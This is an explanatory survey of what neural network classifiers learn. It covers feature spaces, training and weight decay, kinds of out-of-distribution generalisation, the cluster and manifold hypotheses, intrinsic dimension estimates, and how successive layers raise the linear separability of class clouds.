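# What neural network classifiers learn: clusters in high-dimensional data and how far they generalise

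## Classifiers, feature spaces and the kinds of generalisation

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "ship". To train a neural network classifier, people collect examples and attach the correct class, called a label, to each one. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs match the labels. These numbers, often many millions of them, are the network's parameters, or weights. Researchers have studied the inner geometry of such networks most closely in image recognition, so most of the examples below are pictures.

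### From pixels to class scores

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels high and 224 pixels wide takes 150,528 numbers, because each pixel needs one each for red, green and blue. This list is a vector, or a single point in a space with 150,528 axes. Any two photographs of this size therefore have a distance between them, but this distance is a poor guide to what they show. Shifting a photograph of a cat a few pixels to the left changes a large share of the numbers, even though it still shows the same cat.

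A network works on this vector in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds some constants, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, separate the final step, which computes the class scores, from everything before it. The earlier part computes a function h(x), which turns the image x into a shorter list of numbers called the feature vector. ResNet-50, a standard image network with fifty layers, reduces the 150,528 numbers to 2,048. Feature vectors are points in the feature space. Earlier layers also have feature vectors, but the term used alone refers to the one from the last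 layer before the class scores.

The final step is a linear classifier. It has one row of weights and one constant (a bias) for each class, and computes the scores Wh(x) + b, where W is the matrix of those rows and b is the list of biases. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

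Three classes and two features are enough to see all of this at work. Suppose that the earlier layers have turned some photograph into the feature vector h = (2, 1), and that the final step has these weights:

| Class | Weights | Bias | Score | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | 0.67 |
| dog | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.24 |
| ship | (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |

The cat score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0 = 3, and its probability is e³ / (e³ + e² + e¹), or about 0.67, so the answer is "cat". With these weights, cat outscores dog wherever the first feature is larger than the second, so the border between the two classes is a straight line through the feature space. With 2,048 features, the border is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line in more dimensions. The final step can produce only flat borders, so the network can label every training image correctly only if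 the earlier layers arrange the images so that flat borders can divide the classes. A set of points that can be divided this way is called linearly separable.

The formula guarantees only that the three probabilities are positive and add up to one. It does not ensure that a network is right 67 per cent of the time when it outputs 0.67. The network also has no way to output "none of these", because the probabilities of cat, dog and ship must add up to one whatever the photograph shows.

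### Training, and two meanings of zero

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The usual one is cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. For the photograph above, the loss is 0.41 if it shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship. The training loss is the average of this loss over all the training examples.

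Gradient descent lowers this average step by step. For each weight, it computes how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small amount that depends on a number called the learning rate. For the cat photograph, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a step that changes only W and b, the weights for cat rise by 0.1 × (1 − 0.67) × (2, 1), roughly (0.07, 0.03), and the weights for dog and ship fall in proportion to the probability each had received. The scores become 3.20, 1.85 and 0.95, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31. In a real network, backpropagation runs the same calculation backwards through all the layers, so training also moves the feature vector h and shapes the feature space. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy and gives the method its full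 name, stochastic gradient descent. Papyan and colleagues used batches of 128 images for most of their datasets and went through each of those datasets 350 times.

Most training recipes add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) writes the quantity to minimise as the loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a small constant. At each step, every weight is multiplied by 1 − ηλ before the usual update, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this shrinks the weights by only 0.005 per cent per step, but the effect accumulates over a long training run, which can have more than a hundred thousand steps.

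Explaining what weight decay is useful for requires distinguishing training error from training loss. Training error is the share of training examples that the network labels wrongly, and training loss is the average cross-entropy. Only the error can reach zero, because softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly one. In the cat example, the label is already correct, so the error on that photograph is zero, but the loss is 0.41. Doubling every weight and bias in the table changes the scores to 6, 4 and 2. The label and every border between classes stay the same, but the loss drops to 0.14. Multiplying the original weights and biases by ten instead reduces the loss to about 0.00005.

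Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the border of a linear classifier trained without weight decay on linearly separable data converges to the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap between the border and the nearest examples. After t steps the loss has fallen roughly in proportion to 1/t. The weights grow without limit, at the rate of log t, but their direction, which fixes the border, converges. This convergence is extremely slow. For almost all datasets, the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/log t, so the border can keep improving long after the classifier has stopped making mistakes on the training data. The proof extends to deep networks only in a restricted setting where training adjusts a single layer.

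Weight decay limits this growth in the weights, so the loss levels off above zero. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a small ResNet on between 10,000 and 5 million images, with the amount of computation fixed, so that training passed over the smallest set 500 times and the largest once. In the runs with many passes, networks trained with weight decay still reached zero training error, but they made fewer errors on new images. This fits poorly with the textbook explanation that weight decay helps by making the network too constrained to memorise its data. D'Angelo and colleagues propose instead that when the learning rate is large, a loss that cannot reach zero keeps the steps of gradient descent noisy, and that this noise steers training towards better solutions. Their central claim is a conjecture, supported by experiments but not proved.

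The terminal phase is the training that continues after the error reaches zero. Papyan and colleagues count it as starting at 99.9 per cent training accuracy (99.6 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs) because several standard datasets contain wrong labels that can make a perfect score impossible.

### Reading a feature space with a linear probe

The most common tool for studying what a network's feature vectors contain is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) describe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Researchers freeze the network so that the probe cannot change it, then train a new linear classifier with softmax on the feature vectors from one layer. If the probe predicts the labels well, the classes are close to linearly separable at that layer. The labels can differ from those used to train the network. For example, a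 probe on a network that names animals can test whether its feature vectors also contain information about the time of day.

Applied to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the probes misclassified 99 per cent of validation images at the input and 31 per cent at the last block of layers. Part of this improvement may come from the later probes having more numbers to work with. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each layer over the height and width of the image, which leaves one number per channel. This gives 2,048 numbers at the last block but only three at the input, one for each colour, which is too few for any classifier to do much with.

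### Four demands beyond the training distribution

A network can label its training examples correctly without generalising, which means labelling other inputs correctly. How well it generalises depends on which other inputs it is tested on. In the standard theory, the training examples are independent draws from a training distribution, a random process that produces pairs of inputs and labels. In-distribution generalisation is accuracy on new draws from the same distribution. Researchers measure it on a test set, a part of the data they set aside before training.

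*Tropical Attention* (2025), a paper on networks that carry out algorithms, defines a network's risk on any test distribution as its expected loss on examples from that distribution. If the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The test is in-distribution when the test and training distributions are the same, and "out-of-distribution" otherwise. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), a study of how image networks represent concepts, notes that several definitions of the term are in use and restricts it to concepts outside the network's list of classes. Other writers use it for changes in lighting or drawing style. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a network "generalises out of distribution" unless they know what was new in the test data.

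**Familiar classes under changed conditions.** In this kind of generalisation, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. The usual formal version is covariate shift, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language systems, defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) illustrates it with PACS, an image dataset in which the training pictures of dogs are photographs, paintings and cartoons and the test pictures are sketches. "Dog" is still the correct label for the sketches, but they lack most of the colours and textures that went with that label in training.

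**New classes.** *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses a network trained on four of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tests it on images from the other six. The network cannot label these images correctly, because it can only choose among the four classes it was trained on. It might still give a usable signal that an image belongs to none of them, or its feature vectors might group the new classes well enough for a linear probe to separate them after a few labelled examples. A network could have either of these abilities without the other.

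Whether an input belongs to a new class or is an unusual example of a familiar one also depends on what the labels cover, which is not always documented. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned documents in sixteen categories. Other researchers had tested classifiers for this collection on receipts, which they took to be outside all sixteen categories, but the audit found receipts in the "budget" category. The researchers had no way of knowing this because the collection's compilers had never published definitions of the categories.

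**New combinations of known attributes.** *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) describes a dataset of birds in front of backgrounds. The training images show waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the test adds waterbirds on land. Only the pairing is new, whereas the sketched dogs had a style that never occurred in training. A training set can easily include all four combinations of two attributes with two values each, but no training set will include all ten billion combinations of ten attributes with ten values each.

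**Unfamiliar tasks.** Someone might ask a network trained to name animals how many animals are in a picture. Even if the picture comes from the same source as the training images, the training data never included that question. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) arranges such demands on a scale. Local generalisation is tolerance of anticipated variation within a fixed context. Broad generalisation is the ability to handle a wide category of tasks and environments without further human help. The far end of the scale covers the whole range of tasks within human experience. New tasks can also differ only slightly from the old ones. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trains networks to infer a rule from a few examples and tests them on rules from outside the training range, but every rule, old or new, is linear. Broad generality requires competence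 on kinds of task and situation that the training data did not sample at all.

### The question

Neural network classifiers group their training data well, and in many cases each class shrinks almost to a single point in feature space, a phenomenon called neural collapse. People disagree about what this implies beyond the training data. Papyan and colleagues connect it with better generalisation, while *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that it is primarily an optimisation phenomenon. A bolder argument is that learned clusters imply broad generality.

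## Clusters and manifolds in the data

A classifier can label new inputs correctly only if they resemble the training examples in ways it can use. Researchers describe this resemblance with three easily confused claims. The cluster assumption is that points in the same cluster usually belong to the same class. The manifold hypothesis is that a point can be described with far fewer numbers than it has coordinates, regardless of its class. Under the union-of-manifolds hypothesis, how many numbers are needed can vary between groups of images, so pictures of the digit 8 may need more than pictures of the digit 1.

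### The cluster assumption

The cluster assumption is that two points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. A class may still span several clusters. For example, handwritten 7s with and without a bar through the stem may well form separate clusters with the same label. The assumption fails where a single cluster mixes classes. It implies that a good border between classes runs through sparsely populated regions, since a border through the middle of a cluster would split that cluster between two classes.

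Whether points form a cluster depends on how distance is measured. A shifted photograph of a cat is far from the original in pixel space, so cat pictures may not cluster there even if they do in a feature space. In many dimensions, even clusters that are almost perfectly separable can fail to show up in the distances between points.

Distances between points in high-dimensional data can bunch around a single value, an effect statisticians call distance concentration. It happens when a distance adds up thousands of independent contributions, whose fluctuations largely cancel. For example, suppose two clouds of points in 10,000 dimensions have centres 6 apart, and each point is its cloud's centre plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Two points from the same cloud differ by noise of variance 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance averages 20,000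 and their distance is typically √20,000, or about 141.42. For two points from different clouds, the gap between the centres adds 6² = 36 to the average squared distance, so the typical distance is √20,036, or about 141.55. Individual distances vary around both values with a standard deviation of about 1, roughly eight times the difference between them. As a result, a point from one's own cloud is nearer than a point from the other cloud only about 54 per cent of the time.

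Projecting every point onto the line through the two centres replaces its 10,000 coordinates with one number. The noise along this line still has standard deviation 1 and the centres are still 6 apart, so a cut halfway between them is 3 standard deviations from each and puts only 0.13 per cent of points on the wrong side.

Projecting the points onto almost any other line barely separates the clouds. *A new model for natural groupings in high-dimensional data* (2019) proves that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the line between the centres. In this example, a random projection typically leaves the centres about 0.06 apart, and the best cut then mislabels about 49 per cent of points. A useful direction therefore has to be estimated from the data, which one can do with labelled points by subtracting the average of one cloud from the average of the other.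 With 100 labelled points per cloud, noise in the averages tilts the line enough that the cut mislabels about 12 per cent of new points. The error falls to about 0.8 per cent with 1,000 points per cloud and to 0.18 per cent with 10,000, which is close to the best possible.

Labels are not always needed to find the line between the centres. The points have variance 10 along this line (if the clouds are equally large) and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction, so principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, can recover it from enough unlabelled points. Distance-based methods need a gap between centres that grows like the fourth root of the number of dimensions, which is of order 10 here, whereas the gap PCA needs depends only on the number of clusters (Cohen-Steiner and De Vitis, 2019, *Spectral Properties of Radial Kernels and Clustering in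 High Dimensions*).

PCA can miss the gap between two clusters. *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (2008) describes two parallel "pancakes", clouds that are wide in every direction except the one that separates them. The directions of greatest variance run along the pancakes rather than across the gap. In other data, no single direction is enough to separate the classes. In *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions* (2024), Cohen, Oz and Levi study two classes whose clouds have the same centre but different shapes. The best classifier for such data is quadratic, so a purely linear network cannot match it, whatever its depth. A small network with squared activations reached 99.9 per cent test accuracy on one version with 100 dimensions and 100,000 samples.

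The two clouds are an extreme case, and real data can be better separated. *Experiments with Random Projection* (2013) measures separation by dividing the distance between two centres by the product of the noise level and the square root of the number of dimensions. The two clouds score 0.06, while handwritten digits, with one Gaussian fitted to each digit, score 0.63. According to the same paper, a low score does not rule out clustering when only one attribute out of many carries the difference. Failing to see clusters in raw distances is therefore weak evidence that the data have none.

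### The distance between differently labelled images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes of real images touch in pixel space. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest of these distances was 0.737 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.212 for CIFAR-10, 0.180 for a subset of ImageNet and 0.094 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 images, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. They cleaned up the ImageNet subset in a similar way.

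These gaps are at least three times as large as the changes researchers usually make to images to fool a classifier. Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if points from different classes are always at least 2r apart. They prove that such a distribution has a classifier that is always right and keeps its answer when every pixel changes by up to r. The theorem covers every image the distribution could produce, but the measurements cover only finite collections, and Yang and colleagues accept that rarer images might lie closer together.

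The measurements are also compatible with images that do not cluster at all. Two CIFAR-10 images could agree on 3,071 of their 3,072 numbers and still be 0.212 apart because of the last one. Every image could be that far from every other image, including those of its own class. Yang and colleagues showed that the classes in these collections do not overlap, which makes perfect classification possible in principle. But a classifier can generalise only if some regularity also relates unseen images to the ones it has seen.

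### The manifold hypothesis

When a fixed camera photographs a mug on a turntable under a constant light, one number, the angle of the turntable, determines each picture, so the pictures trace a closed curve through pixel space. Varying the brightness of the light adds a second number and widens the curve into a surface. A manifold is a smooth shape of this kind with any number of dimensions, where d coordinates are enough to specify a position near any given point. The number d is the intrinsic dimension, and the dimension of the surrounding space (150,528 for the photographs in the previous section) is the ambient dimension. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data lie on or near a manifold whose intrinsic dimension is far below the ambient one. Moving along such a manifold from one picture to another is one meaning of interpolation.

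The claim that data lie near a low-dimensional surface can be tested only if the surface is limited, because a sufficiently contorted curve passes through any finite set of points. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) therefore fixes three quantities in advance: the dimension d, a maximum volume V and a minimum reach τ. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has reach 5, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. A surface that bends sharply or nearly touches itself has a small reach. The test is whether some surface within these limits has a small mean squared distance from the data.

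Neither the cluster assumption nor the manifold hypothesis implies the other. The two Gaussian clouds satisfy the cluster assumption but not the manifold hypothesis, because their noise fills all 10,000 dimensions. Portraits divided into people under 40 and over 40 could lie on a smooth surface of few dimensions and have no gap between the classes, because people age continuously.

### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

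Estimates of intrinsic dimension rest on counting neighbours. If points cover a flat sheet evenly, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them quadruples the number of points inside. On a d-dimensional surface, the count grows as the radius to the power d. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, derive the simplest estimator from this rule. If r₁ is the distance to a point's tenth nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to its twentieth, the count has doubled between them, so

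d ≈ log 2 / (log r₂ − log r₁).

With r₁ = 1, the estimated dimension is 3 when r₂ = 1.26, about 23 when r₂ = 1.03, and 35 when r₂ = 1.02. At higher dimensions the distances to the two neighbours are nearly equal, so a tiny error in either distance causes a large error in the estimate.

The widely used maximum likelihood estimator of dimension uses the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours. It averages log(T_k / T_j) over j = 1 to k − 1, where T_j is the distance to the jth neighbour, and takes the reciprocal. A variant called TwoNN uses only the ratio of the second distance to the first. On a d-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds μ for a fraction μ⁻ᵈ of points. On a flat sheet, a quarter of points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, but in 20 dimensions only about one in a million does.

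Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied the maximum likelihood estimator to standard image sets:

| Image set | Numbers per image | Estimate with k = 3 | Estimate with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so Pope and colleagues checked the estimator on synthetic images. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, to generate pictures of basenji dogs. They varied only 10 of the numbers and held the rest at zero, so the dimension of the resulting set could not exceed 10. The estimates converged to around 10 as the number of images grew. This is good evidence that the estimator works on the complicated surfaces that images form,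 at least at that dimension. The test does not show whether real photographs lie on such a surface, because BigGAN's pictures do so by construction.

Low intrinsic dimension would explain how networks learn from so few examples. Trying two values for each of d coordinates takes 2ᵈ samples, which is 8,192 for d = 13 and a number with more than 900 digits for d = 3,072. Learning theory similarly predicts that the number of examples needed to find a border between classes grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues tested this prediction by training ResNet-18 to tell synthetic basenjis from synthetic beagles, generated by BigGAN with 16, 32, 64 or 128 of its input numbers free to vary. With more numbers free, the network needed more training images to reach the same test error. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the intrinsic dimension fixed, made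 almost no difference to how many it needed.

The pattern was less consistent on real images. Classifiers generally needed more examples to separate pairs of classes from image sets with higher estimated dimension, but this order did not always hold when training sets were small. SVHN and CIFAR-10 were also closer in difficulty than their estimated dimensions suggested. Pope and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension matters for generalisation, but that other properties of the data matter too.

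### What the estimates depend on

The measured dimension of a dataset depends on the scale of measurement, much as a garden hose looks like a line from across the garden and like a surface from close up. Noise adds to this effect. At a fine enough scale, a photograph with independent sensor noise in every pixel varies in as many ways as it has pixels. *eDCF* (Gupta, Nagarsekar and colleagues, 2025) describes estimates that noise inflates at fine scales and that settle at lower values at coarser ones. A figure for the dimension of ImageNet therefore means little without a scale, and the choice of k in the table above is partly a choice of scale.

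Estimators of intrinsic dimension also err in both directions. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 slightly noisy points from spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were between 2 and 18 times too high, and a one-dimensional shape was estimated at 18.7 dimensions. When the true dimension is high, estimators usually underestimate it. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that this happens with both TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

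Adding data improves these estimates only slowly. According to *HomID* (2025), a benchmark for the estimators, the number of samples needed to keep neighbourhoods equally well filled grows exponentially with the dimension. At that rate, going from 10 dimensions to 40 multiplies the required sample by about ten trillion. Pope and colleagues' check at 10 dimensions is therefore less reassuring for ImageNet, where the estimates reach 43, than for MNIST. Their results support any particular dimension count less strongly than they support the broader conclusion that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

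Some researchers now use dimension estimates only for comparison. *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a set of photographs taken at six light levels, uses only how the estimate changes with the light, not its absolute value. Such comparisons are reliable only if the error stays roughly constant across the things compared. Schulte and Rügamer prove that it does not inside neural networks, because the estimates rise between layers even though the true dimension cannot.

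### One manifold or several

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is implausible for images, and proposes that the data lie on several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions. The difference in dimension distinguishes this from the single-manifold hypothesis, because mathematicians count several separate surfaces of equal dimension as one manifold.

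Brown and colleagues tested the two parts separately. To test for disconnection, they used the fact that a continuous function maps a connected region to a connected region. An image generator that continuously transforms random noise from one connected region therefore produces a connected set of images. If the real images fall into separate pieces, the generator will also produce some that belong to none of them, such as shapes halfway between a 2 and an 8. Training a separate generator for each class avoids this.

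With the same amount of computation, the separate generators had better image-quality scores than the single one on MNIST (13.5 against 19.1, where lower is better), CIFAR-10 (133.3 against 146.7) and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. When Brown and colleagues split these datasets at random instead of by class, the separate generators scored worse than a single one, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain.

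The other two image sets give less support. On CIFAR-100 the separate generators did much worse, scoring 209.9 against 145.0, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. On SVHN the difference was well within the margin of error, and the random split had the best average of the three. Even the clear results could have another explanation, since a single generator would probably also do worse if thin bridges of rare images connected the classes.

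For the second part, Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class. The estimates varied widely within every image set except SVHN, and the range stayed similar for different values of k. Classes with higher estimates were harder to classify, which extends Pope and colleagues' finding from whole image sets to individual classes.

### Whether the surfaces are smooth

*Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that the term "manifold hypothesis" conflates low dimension with smoothness, which are separate properties. Three lines that meet in a Y form a one-dimensional shape that is not a manifold, because no single coordinate describes the neighbourhood of the junction. A 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold, but it is not low-dimensional.

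Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) test smoothness directly in language models, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and give each token a learned list of numbers, its embedding. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, they note that the test by Fefferman and colleagues cannot be run because it never gives the values of key constants, and they offer a practical one. They count the tokens within radius r of a given token and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. Near any point of a manifold, the plot should be a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension. A statistically significant change of slope at radii within the reach is evidence against a manifold at that token.

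All four language models that Robinson and colleagues examined failed the test at some tokens: 68 of 50,257 in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia, and 33 and 40 of 32,016 in Llemma and Mistral. These counts are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The significance level was 0.001, and unless that threshold already allows for the number of tokens tested, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in a vocabulary of 50,000. The smallest p-values, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, are stronger evidence, and the paper reports them as allowing for multiple tests. The estimated dimension also varies widely between tokens. In GPT-2, at small radii, a quarter of the tokens have estimates of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more.

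Robinson and colleagues had to judge the reach by inspecting plots, so a smooth surface with very sharp bends could still fit the data. Token embeddings are vectors that a network has learned for a finite vocabulary, so photographs may not have the same irregularities.

No finite sample can prove that data lie on a manifold. Choi (2026) shows in *Manifold Hypothesis* how to certify, under stated assumptions about noise and coverage, that a smooth surface lies within a given distance of the data. The data may still branch or have sharp edges at scales smaller than that distance, and ruling this out would require conditions at every scale. Some theorists therefore no longer require smoothness everywhere. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) models data as lying near a union of smooth manifolds of different dimensions. These manifolds may cross, and the model treats the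 crossings as exceptional points.

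## How successive layers separate the classes

Even when two classes each lie on a smooth surface of few dimensions, a hyperplane may not be able to separate them, because the surfaces can curve around each other. The earlier layers therefore have to rearrange the images before the final step can divide them. To track this, researchers pass all the images of one class through a network and record the numbers that a given layer computes for each image. The resulting cloud of points is called an object manifold. The term comes from neuroscience, where the responses of many neurons to one object, seen from every angle and distance, form a continuous surface. The points for photographs of different cats need not form a smooth surface, so they may not be a manifold in the strict sense.

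### Separability that comes free

A hyperplane can divide almost any points if there are enough dimensions. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, start from a theorem by the information theorist Thomas Cover about P points in N dimensions. If each point gets one of two labels, there are 2ᴾ possible labellings. Suppose that the hyperplane must pass through the origin and that the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a hyperplane can produce is then

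2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. The share is exactly half when P = 2N, and it falls more steeply around that value as N grows. In 100 dimensions, a hyperplane can produce nearly every labelling of 150 points, half of those of 200 points, and fewer than one in a thousand of those of 250 points.

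The theorem holds for any labels, even ones chosen by coin toss. In the 2,048-dimensional feature space of ResNet-50, a hyperplane can separate 2,048 points in general position however they are labelled. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) also reports that two classes become more likely to be linearly separable as the number of features rises. Evidence that the network has grouped images by class therefore has to come from a linear probe's accuracy on images it was not trained on, since a probe in such a space could perfectly separate a few hundred training images whatever their labels.

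### From points to clouds

Chung and colleagues replace each point with a cloud and require the whole cloud to fall on one side of the hyperplane. They sort P clouds into two groups at random and ask whether a hyperplane can separate the groups. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a hyperplane can separate them with high probability. *Neural population geometry* (2021), a review of this approach, also describes capacity as a storage limit, the largest number of classes a linear classifier can read from a layer.

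The capacity is Cover's value of 2 when each cloud has shrunk to a single point. At the other extreme, each cloud extends without limit in D directions. To keep such a cloud on one side, a hyperplane must run parallel to all D directions, which uses up D dimensions per cloud and PD in total. It then has to separate P points in the remaining N − PD dimensions, so the limit is P = 2(N − PD), or P/N = 1/(D + ½). In 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane can therefore separate about 2,000 points but only about 95 unlimited ten-dimensional clouds. The capacity for real clouds lies between these extremes.

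The hyperplane with the widest margin depends on at most one point from each cloud, called the anchor point, which may be an image or a weighted average of several images. A cloud's anchor point changes with the other clouds and how they are grouped. For example, the anchor point of a dog cloud might lie near the huskies when the hyperplane has to separate dogs from wolves, and near the Great Danes when it has to separate dogs from horses. Averaging the anchor points over many arrangements shows which parts of a cloud matter for separation.

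Separating random groupings is harder than what most classifiers have to do. A classifier with many classes usually has to separate one class from all the others, and a hyperplane can do this with more clouds than when it has to split them into two equal groups. But Chung and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when the clouds are large compared with the distances between them.

### The number of dimensions that clouds need

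Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, ask how many dimensions a given set of clouds needs. They project the clouds onto random subspaces and define N_crit as the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds stay linearly separable at least half the time. The capacity is then P/N_crit. Their formula is

N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

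P is the number of classes. D, the effective dimension, measures how many directions a cloud's anchor points spread along. R, the effective radius, measures how far those points spread, relative to the distances between the clouds' centres. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the clouds have shrunk further than separation requires.

With ten classes, D = 10, Ψ = 0.9 and radius R = 1, N_crit is 100 / (0.9 × 2), or about 56. Halving the radius to 0.5 raises the factor of 2 to 5 and reduces N_crit to about 22. Halving D instead, with the radius still at 1, would reduce it to about 28. The radius matters much less for large clouds. Halving it from 4 to 2 reduces N_crit only from 105 to 89.

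These examples keep Ψ fixed, which cannot hold for very small clouds. If it did, the formula would imply that ten clouds fit into almost no dimensions as R approached zero. But by Cover's theorem, ten random points need five dimensions for an even chance of being separable. The utility Ψ therefore falls towards zero as the clouds shrink to points.

### Capacity across the layers

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured capacity in three networks trained on ImageNet: the eight-layer AlexNet, the deeper VGG-16, and ResNet-50. They repeated the measurement for five different selections of 50 classes. In one version, each cloud contained only the highest-scoring tenth of the images in its class. In AlexNet, the dimension of these clouds fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer,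 and their radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8.

Putting these values into the formula gives a rough estimate of their effect, although the two papers define dimension and radius slightly differently. If the utility stayed the same, the number of dimensions needed per class would fall nearly sevenfold, with a factor of 4 from the lower dimension and 1.7 from the smaller radius.

Cohen and colleagues also shuffled the images between classes, which destroys any structure the clouds have. At the pixels, the real clouds had about the same capacity as the shuffled ones, so grouping images by the kind of object they show barely helps a hyperplane separate them there. In the last layers, the real clouds had about ten times the capacity of the shuffled ones. Networks with random weights barely raised capacity above its level at the pixels, so the gain comes from training and not from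 the architecture alone.

Another test used smooth clouds, each made by shifting or distorting a single image. For the most strongly distorted images, capacity grew almost a hundredfold between the pixels and the last layer.

The operations inside a layer often have opposite effects. Replacing negative numbers with zero usually reduces the clouds' radius and makes their centres less correlated, but raises their dimension. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, lowers radius and dimension but usually makes the centres more correlated. In trained networks, a convolution, which applies a set of small filters across the image, followed by these two operations consistently reduced the correlations and tended to reduce radius and dimension too.

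Cohen and colleagues altered the clouds to find out which properties raise capacity. Replacing each cloud with a ball of the same dimension and radius left capacity almost unchanged. When they fixed the radius of the balls at its value in the pixels and let only the dimension change from layer to layer as it did in the network, capacity was still 90 per cent of its full value in early layers and 55 per cent in the last ones. Changing only the radius raised capacity little. This is good evidence that lower dimension is the main cause of higher capacity, but none of the alterations tested whether it also raises accuracy on new images.

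### The rise and fall of estimated dimension

Intrinsic dimension gives a different picture of the early layers. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied the TwoNN estimator to 14 networks trained on ImageNet. They used 500 images from each of the seven largest classes and averaged the seven estimates. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the average rose to between 100 and 120 in the first 20 to 40 per cent of the layers, then fell towards the output. Ansuini and colleagues treat values above about 20 as lower bounds.

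For the last hidden layer, they used about 2,000 training images from all the classes. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates also made fewer errors on test images, with a correlation of 0.94. (An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest scores.)

This correlation does not show that compression makes networks generalise. The 14 networks come from only three families and also differ in depth and design, either of which could lower both the dimension and the error. Among the ResNets alone the correlation was 0.99, but there were only five, and they differed in depth. Ansuini and colleagues also followed one VGG-16 through training on CIFAR-10. The estimated dimension of its last hidden layer dropped at first and then slowly rose, even though the network did not overfit substantially.

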